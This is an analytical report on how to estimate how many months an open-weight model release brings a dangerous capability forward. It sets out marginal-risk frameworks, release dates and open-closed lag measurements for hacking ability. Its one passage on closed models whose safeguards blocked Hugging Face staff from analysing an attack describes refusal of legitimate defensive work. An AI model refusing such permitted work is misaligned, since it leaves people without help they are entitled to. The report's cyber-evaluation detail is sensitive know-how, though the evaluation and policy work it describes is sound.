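# Open release as earlier availability: estimating the months advanced and the risk they carry

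## What it means for an open release to bring a capability forward

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a model adjusts during training to store what it learns. Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that the developer controls. People use it through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor how they use it, refuse requests and withdraw access.

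If a developer doesn't publish the weights of a very capable model, another may publish an equivalent before long, since other developers are usually not far behind. An open release can therefore be treated as giving the public a dangerous capability sooner than it otherwise would have had it, and the risk of the release as the risk of that extra time. This replaces a dispute about openness with the question of how many months earlier the capability becomes available, which someone can at least try to answer. However, a release sometimes changes more than the date.

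### What a developer gives up by publishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available. The developer need not publish the training data or code, and may attach a licence that forbids some uses. The paper identifies five distinguishing properties of open models: more people can access them, users can customise them more deeply, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot rescind access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. Users can also train away the safeguards.

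According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have monitored their use or banned them.

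Access to a closed model can also be cut off entirely. In 2026 the Trump administration banned access worldwide to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears about hacking, and lifted the ban at the end of June, Lawfare reported. Access to published weights can't be cut off this way. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop new downloads, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing copies remain and users can pass them between computers. Even weights released to a limited group can spread beyond it. Meta gave the first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but it leaked online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

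A developer can widen access to a model in steps, from internal use to vetted users, then a monitored service, and finally public weights. This is called staged release. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, whose largest weights came out 264 days after the announcement. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. That boundary suits this report because a developer can pause or reverse any earlier step but cannot undo the publication of weights, which makes publishing too early harder to correct than waiting too long.

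### Marginal risk, and marginal to what

The idea of judging a release by what it adds comes from the same 2024 paper. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. They propose six steps for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes the existing risk, reviews the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties.

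"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" uses a biological example to show what its procedure guards against. An open language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet, so showing that the model can produce it establishes very little about added risk. The paper checked seven published studies of misuse against its six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. In its own trial runs, it judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024, and the Mythos episode suggests that such judgements can become badly outdated.

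Added risk has to be measured against a baseline, and the framework leaves the choice of baseline open. Kapoor and colleagues mostly compare with the status quo, but they allow "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines", such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only as a hosted service. One could also compare with the world as it would soon have become without the release. People switch between comparing with today and comparing with the near future without noticing, partly because the two often give the same answer.

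OpenAI compared gpt-oss, the open-weight series it published in August 2025, with existing models. On questions about the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting behind biological threats, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already performed comparably. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed no substantially greater danger than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard is "a moving target", and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks. So gpt-oss added little to the capabilities that were already available or soon would be.

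The harm from an open release depends on both how much it improves on the open models available today and how long it would have taken someone else to match it. Suppose an open model can do something no open model has done before, while two competitors are six weeks from publishing the same thing. The release is a large step beyond today's open models, but it brings the capability forward by only six weeks. Or suppose a model improves only slightly on what people can already download, but nobody else would have reached its level for two years. That release looks negligible compared with today's models, but people get the small improvement two years earlier.

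The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a further drawback of relying on today's baseline alone. Each release that passes raises the baseline, so every release in a series can look acceptable beside the one before it even as the increments compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

Whether a capability "already exists" also depends on whether people can use it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal where an open model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. That seems right, but a closed model that refuses dangerous requests does not make those capabilities accessible, however many subscribers it has. How far it counts depends on how well its safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. Estimates of harm also depend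 on the baseline. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* puts the expected toll of open models that significantly help amateurs at around 100,000 deaths a year, compared with a world that has no such open models and whose closed models are well guarded. That figure does not measure the harm from a single release if an equivalent model would have followed within months.

### Three dates

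Three dates make the comparison with the future exact. C is the date on which a closed model first shows the capability. R is the date of the open release under judgement. N is the date on which the capability would have become widely available without that release. "Widely available" means usable without effective safeguards, at a cost and on hardware within reach of the people whose misuse one fears. The dates in this timeline are invented:

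| Date (invented) | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | A closed model first shows the capability | C |
| 1 December 2030 | A laboratory publishes the weights of a model that matches it | R |
| 1 April 2031 | Another developer would have made the capability widely available anyway | N |

The open-closed lag is R minus C, the time an open-weight model took to match the closed one. Here it is nine months. The months advanced are N minus R, or zero if N is not later than R. Here the release brought the capability forward by four months. The nine-month lag is not part of this calculation.

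The lag and the months advanced can change independently, though they are easy to confuse because both measure a gap between an open model and something else. If C and R stay the same but the other developer would have needed until June 2032, the lag is still nine months, while the months advanced rise from four to eighteen. If the other developer had already published in October 2030, the lag of the December release would still be nine months, but the release would not bring the capability forward at all. A nine-month lag between closed and open models therefore does not show that an open release brings a capability forward by nine months.

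In the extreme case, a laboratory publishes its own best model on the day the model first shows the capability. C and R coincide, so the lag is zero. If rival open models would have needed eight months to catch up (again a made-up figure), the release advances the capability by eight months. Because the lag is zero, this is the largest advance possible given when those rivals would have caught up. The usual lag of *other* developers' open models is evidence about N, so an assessor will want it. But it is a poor substitute for N itself, because an average is little guide to whether any particular developer would have published.

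Anyone can look up C and R, though people may disagree somewhat about what counts as matching. But once the weights are out, nobody can observe N, because it depends on what would have happened without the release.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws a similar distinction by asking whom a developer delays when it keeps a model closed. It separates the gap between release dates from the time a given actor needs to find a substitute, and both from an attack that somebody actually carries out. A state agency may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model's behaviour by training on its answers, or buy access through an intermediary. For that agency, N may have come before R, in which case the release advances nothing. For an opportunist with no such routes, the release brings the capability forward by the full time between R and N. N therefore applies only to a specified group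 of people, and the definition of wide availability has to say who they are.

The start of the period also needs care, because counting from R overstates the advance if the people one fears could not use the model until some months later. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and Commey observes that for anyone without such hardware, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable". Renting the hardware narrows that gap for people who can pay.

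### Why the capability would have spread anyway

All of this assumes that N exists, meaning that someone would eventually have made the capability widely available. The best-known argument for this assumption is in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their worry that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, but she objects to the idea of preventing access indefinitely.

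Toner distinguishes two things a policy might try to restrict: the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, and a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of training the most capable model keeps rising, so only a few organisations with enormous computing clusters can stay at the frontier, and a government can hope to keep track of them. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of replicating it keeps falling. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, so that inspectors who started by monitoring enrichment plants would eventually have to monitor everyone with a plot of land.

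Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, they add, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. The tenfold fall is a vendor's claim, and the count of models reflects growing budgets as much as falling prices, but both suggest that a given level of capability is becoming easier to reach. A limit set at an absolute level therefore applies to more and smaller actors each year, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would become impractical as well as undesirable. They consider limits on relative performance more feasible.

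Misuse mostly requires a fixed level of capability, since a pathogen does not become less dangerous when better models appear. The cost of reaching that level falls over time, which is a reason to treat an open release as changing the date when the capability becomes available. Falling cost is much less useful for estimating N, the number of months by which the release advances that date. Cheaper replication means that more organisations could publish a comparable model, but N depends on when one of them does.

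In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA expected open models to match the behaviour and performance of leading closed ones "within months or years", and so recommended watching closed models as a leading indicator. That wide range reflected the advice the agency had received. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI counted some 28 months from GPT-2 to the first comparable open model and about eight from GPT-3.5 to Llama 2. The 28-month figure is odd, because OpenAI itself published GPT-2's weights within nine months. Meta and Hugging Face doubted that anyone could give a general estimate. The comment most relevant to N came from EleutherAI, a group that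 builds open models, which said that funding is the main constraint on open models and that a handful of wealthy people can withdraw it on a whim.

### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous capability is going to spread, the time before it does is valuable. Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears and when it is widely available the adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples of preparation, which she offers as a non-expert's sketch, include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

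In the invented timeline, the release shortens the buffer from thirteen months (C to N) to nine (C to R). The open-closed lag is the nine months of preparation time that society got, and the months advanced are the four it lost. This calculation holds only if the release puts the capability within reach of the people in question and the buffer begins at C, though it can begin earlier. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to push back the date of wide availability, which includes the existing habit of publishing open equivalents only after a delay. The other is to forecast capabilities better, so that preparation can start before any model shows them.

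The value of a month of buffer depends on whether anyone uses it. Like Toner, Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, treats the lead of closed models, which he puts at roughly six months, as time to warn of dangerous AI systems and prepare for them. For misuse by criminals, however, he expects governments to do little before the first serious incident and a great deal after it, and he thinks early attacks would be small enough for that to be tolerable. If he is right, much of the useful adaptation happens after R, and a shorter buffer does less harm than Toner's argument implies. He concedes that the main danger in this reasoning is that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a very large one.

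Toner also notes limits to her argument. Very fast progress could bring several threats at once and leave no usable buffer. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case the danger would begin after the weights were released. She does not extend the argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she sees no comparable experience of adapting.

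### What an assessor has to estimate

To judge whether a release is harmful or beneficial overall, an assessor needs the monthly risk and the monthly benefit as well as the months advanced. Monthly risk is the expected extra harm from one month in which the capability is widely available, and monthly benefit is the expected extra good from the same month. In the simplest case, the assessor multiplies each rate by the months advanced and compares the results, but either rate may change over time.

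Releasing a model earlier also brings its benefits forward. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not account for what society loses when a developer doesn't release a model. The benefits they describe elsewhere in the paper include research that needs access to weights, competition between suppliers, and products that firms can build on private data without sending it to anyone. Open models can also help with defence. After AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

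The benefits of an open release should be measured against the same baseline as its harms. If an equivalent open model would otherwise have arrived in April, an assessment of a December release should count only four months of added research and defence, and only four months of added misuse. A developer is using two baselines if they say the danger was coming anyway but count the benefits as though they would never have come without the release.

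## Naming the capability and measuring how far open models trail

C, R and N are dates on which a capability reaches somebody, so an assessor has to define the capability before looking for them. A worry such as "this model helps novices attack networks" is too vague because it fits almost any date. Some chatbot has probably helped a novice with an attack every year since chatbots became popular.

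### Turning a worry into a level

Specifying the task, success rate, budget, user and hardware turns the worry into a level that a model either reaches or doesn't. The table specifies them for network attacks. It uses a real test, but the thresholds are only examples.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 hosts, starting from inside it |
| Success rate | The complete attack in at least half of the attempts |
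| Budget | 100 million tokens and $100 per attempt |
| User | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, who starts the run and does not guide it |
| Hardware | Machines that anyone can rent by the hour |

The task comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A model that passes can therefore attack a weakly defended network from the inside. If the concern is breaking into a well-defended bank, the required level of capability is higher and models reach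 it later.

Whether open-weight models have reached a capability level can depend on the success rate chosen as the threshold. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on this network. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). With a threshold of one success in ten, open-weight models had reached the level by 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published K3's weights, but K3 fell well short of a threshold of one in two.

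A low threshold makes sense where a failed attempt has little consequence. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, someone who tries seven times has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

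The budget matters because models do better when they can work for longer. Evaluators usually set it in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours an expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was rated at 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, its rating rose to 10.5 hours. If the capability level were set at five hours, the model would reach it only with the 10-million-token budget.

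Specifying the user is harder, because most of these tests measure what a model does alone, while the concern is what a person does with it. UK AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit someone with a technical background and limited security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. If the concern is that novices will be able to do practitioners' work, the model must solve the practitioner tasks, but the novice must also be able to set it up and recognise a worthwhile target. AISI's tests don't cover those abilities.

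### How cost and hardware move the date

Price probably keeps few of the people one would worry about here from using open-weight models, although weights that are free to download can still be too expensive to run. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI found that one 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten of these runs with GLM-5.2 would cost $460. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

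These prices are only a rough guide, however. They apply to the developer's own hosted service, where the developer can still monitor or ban users. Someone who wants to avoid that has to find another host or run the model themselves, and may pay more. Runs can also fail, so a user has to budget for the cost per success rather than the cost per run. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for cyber tasks.

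An open model's apparent savings also depend on which closed model it is compared with. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar measured ability. V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. The large savings in AISI's comparison partly reflect the Opus models' high prices.

When a capability is too expensive at first, the user's wait depends on how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used current and historical prices to estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If a success costs *p* today, the user can spend *b*, and prices fall by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is log(*p*/*b*) / log(*f*). In a hypothetical case where a success costs $2,000 and the user has $100, the price must fall twentyfold, which takes about 16 months if prices fall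 tenfold a year and 22 months if they fall fivefold. The paper's estimate comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so applying it to hacking is an extrapolation.

Hardware can delay people who will not or cannot rent it. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how far open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models of any kind. A copy of its page on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months, using an NVIDIA RTX 5090 that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI based this estimate on four measures, including two sets of exam questions and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

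That finding is now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject through October 2026, has no newer measurement for consumer hardware. None of the four measures tests long autonomous attacks, and the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3, are now far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. An assessor should therefore give separate dates for people who can rent a cluster and people who rely on a home computer. For the second group, the 2025 figure is only weak evidence of a delay of months rather than years.

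### The matching method

Once the level is fixed, the basic method for measuring the lag has three steps:

1. Score the open model on a set of tests.
2. Find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests.
3. Subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into one number, can be used to estimate the lag. In the May 2026 edition, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Of these two closed models, only Gemini 3 Pro reached Kimi's score, so the lag is five months.

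An assessor could just as reasonably say that Kimi K2.6 performs like GPT-5, because GPT-5 has the closest score. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lag of more than eight months. With the same scores and dates, matching to the nearest model instead of the first one to do at least as well increases the estimate by more than half.

When an open model scores slightly below a closed one, the difference may be chance, so measuring the lag requires deciding whether to count the two as equal. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI treated models as equal when their scores did not differ significantly. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

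Putting models on one scale takes some statistics, because they have not all taken the same tests. CAISI borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On this scale, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, so Opus's odds of solving any given task are about three times as high.

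An assessor who has already chosen a capability level should measure the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Matching whole models instead can give a shorter lag. Suppose a closed model reaches the level in January and a much stronger one appears in May. In September, an open model jumps from below the level to match the May model. The open model is four months behind the model it matches, but the level took eight months to reach open weights.

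### What the measurements found

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed in general capability by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It drew one curve for the best score any model had reached and another for the best open score, then averaged the horizontal distance between them in months. The gap varied widely. GPT-4's lead lasted 14 months, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

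For the May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. The lag averaged four months. This is little evidence that the lag has grown, since four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed how it averaged.

CAISI estimates longer lags for general capability. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and found it similar to GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that June model with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

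There are more measurements for hacking than for any other dangerous capability. In its July 2026 study, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

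CAISI ran different cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and also matched it with Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. Because the two institutes used largely separate tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The earlier study that produced the token-budget figures above found that Z.ai's older GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The study used a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. According to AgentLab's summary, the length of task that leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, a 5.7-month lag means GLM-5 could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

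In October 2026, Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which placed GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, this index includes security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Epoch first assembled it for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a software weakness. A lag on this index is therefore a weaker measure of how far open models trail in finding weaknesses or moving through a network.

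| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Two open models, short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
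| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Nobody appears to have published a lag in months for dangerous biological capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but scored only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. The general science benchmarks include biology, but they consist of exam-style questions. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its best closed model on one date and reported the difference in percentage points. Converting that difference into months would require scores for a series of older closed models. Using the cyber lag for biology would be a guess, and UK AISI warns that its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. Anyone assessing biological risk has to commission the measurement or give a wide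 range for the lag.

### Sources of error

Public benchmarks tend to make open models look more capable than they are. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. CAISI's own results also differ between public and unpublished tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave V4 Pro 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

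The usual explanation is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which Epoch AI considers plausible. This can't be the full explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed badly on CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges. Some public tests are too easy to separate the best models. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95%, so a lag calculated from that test would be zero.

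Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to get the best out of a model, usually makes the lag look longer than it is. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Small choices in testing can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored about 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the UK AISI / CAISI figure from later that month. After a release, thousands of people can look for better prompts and tools, or train the model further, so its real ability may exceed what evaluators measured in the first weeks.

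A faulty host has the same effect. Anyone can host an open model, and a configuration mistake lowers its scores without any visible failure. To guard against this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, while AISI relied on outside hosts. Kimi K3's hosting arrangement restricted which tests the two institutes could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. They concluded that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models, but did not express the gap in months.

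The measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. In Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, the average lag was four months when an open model had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and six months when the open model's own score had to be higher. Sparse testing shortens the lag measured under the first rule, because a model with less data has scores that vary more between resamplings and so meets the 5% threshold more easily. Epoch also reported that open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This suggests that four months may be too low.

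Release dates introduce an error that better testing cannot remove. The publication date is the right one for an open model, but a closed model can show a capability weeks or months before customers can use it, and some models are never released. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Counting from public release therefore makes C too late and the lag too short. Suppose the capability first appeared inside a laboratory three months before the product launch. If the published lag was four months, the actual lag was seven.

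Finally, matching can measure a gap only after an open model has closed it. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview made a large advance on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model had caught up. An average of the gaps that have closed omits this one, although it may be the longest. UK AISI tested open models that matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and it similarly warns that their lag does not predict how long others will take to match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

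### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, in large part because the studies tested different things. CAISI put the same model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. UK AISI found a shorter lag on short tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks, and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at judging from photographs how furniture fits together. Because the lag varies by domain, an average across domains may be wrong for the one that matters.

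The choice of index affects the measured lag even for general capability. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applied the matching method to Epoch's index, after someone else had applied it to an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and found a noticeably different history of the lag, especially towards the end.

The studies also measure the lag at different moments. The best open score rises only when a better open model comes out, so the lag is shortest on that day and grows by a day every day until the next such release. AISI subtracted release dates, which gives the lag at its shortest. Epoch's daily average also includes the days between releases. Had no better open model followed GLM-5.2, its four-month lag on short tasks in June would have been seven months by mid-September. Epoch's average of only four months is therefore more surprising, though the lenient matching rule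 probably accounts for some of it. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones and bases its eight-month estimate partly on trend lines, which smooth out the jumps in scores.

These differences also make it hard to say whether open models are catching up. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly over a similar period, and its cyber estimate for October is at the top of AISI's range. These estimates compare different models on different tasks, so a trend drawn through all of them would mostly reflect changes in method.

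AISI's long simulated attacks are the closest match to the network attack in the table at the start, and they suggest a lag of about seven months. Four months would be a sensible lower figure for attacks made up of short, separate tasks. The true lag could be longer than either figure because closed models are counted only from their public release. None of these figures is an estimate of the months advanced.

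## Estimating when the capability would have been available anyway

How much the open-closed lag helps in estimating N depends on who is publishing. Suppose a developer that normally keeps its models closed publishes its best one. Without that release, the public would have had to wait for open developers to catch up, so N is roughly C plus the usual lag, L. The months advanced are then

N − R ≈ L − (R − C).

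A release on date C advances availability by the full lag, and each month the developer waits reduces that advance by a month. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months for hacking, so a release two months after C would bring the capability forward by about two to five months.

When an open developer publishes a model, that release ends the lag, so the estimate depends on how long someone else would have taken to publish a comparable open model.

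Even for a closed developer, the average lag can be misleading if the model is unusually far ahead. Dividing the model's lead by the pace at which open models improve gives a rough check. The best open score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 0.9 points a month between late May 2025 and April 2026. Closed models led by 8 points on average in 2026, and open models would need about nine months to close that gap at the same pace. This is about twice the average lag of four months.

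### The record of past releases

For an open developer's release, N is the date of the earliest comparable release by anyone else, so it tends to be earlier when there are more rivals. Suppose three rivals each independently have a 20% chance (an invented figure) of publishing a comparable model in any given month. The chance that at least one publishes in a given month is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the average wait is about two months. With only one such rival, the average wait would be five months.

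Past releases give some idea of how soon a capability would have been available anyway. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight models released from February 2023 to August 2026, an average of one every two and a half months. The longest gap was the six months between OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5 in February 2026. But a key release is not always as capable as the one before it. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored 5 points below a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier.

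A stricter count includes only releases that set a new record for open models. The table uses the models that Epoch AI labels as open-weight.

| Open model | Release date | Index score | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 129 |
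| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 83 |

The average wait was 82 days, or 2.7 months. This is a sensible starting point for an open model that has just set a record, but it needs some adjustment.

A rival only has to match the release for the capability to be available anyway. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within about 0.2 points of Qwen3 after 104 days, 25 days before DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Qwen3. The last wait in the table, however, is between two Moonshot models, K2.5 and K2.6. If Moonshot had held back K2.5 because it was dangerous, it would presumably have held back the stronger K2.6 too. An assessor should therefore measure the wait until another developer's model matches the release.

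The timing of the release also matters. If rivals published exactly every 82 days and all their models were good enough, a release on a random day would come an average of 41 days before the next rival model. The wait is longer after a large step forward, because the next rival model may not match it.

A general index may also not reflect the capability in question. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. For hacking risk, the relevant wait is the time until an open model does as well on hacking tests, which have far fewer dated results.

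### Announced plans and forecasts

A rival's announcement can narrow the estimate considerably, but it usually comes shortly before the release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, it promised to release the weights by 27 July, and did. Anyone deciding on 17 July whether to publish a weaker model could have estimated with some confidence that N was ten days away. But announced dates sometimes slip. Transformer noted that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing.

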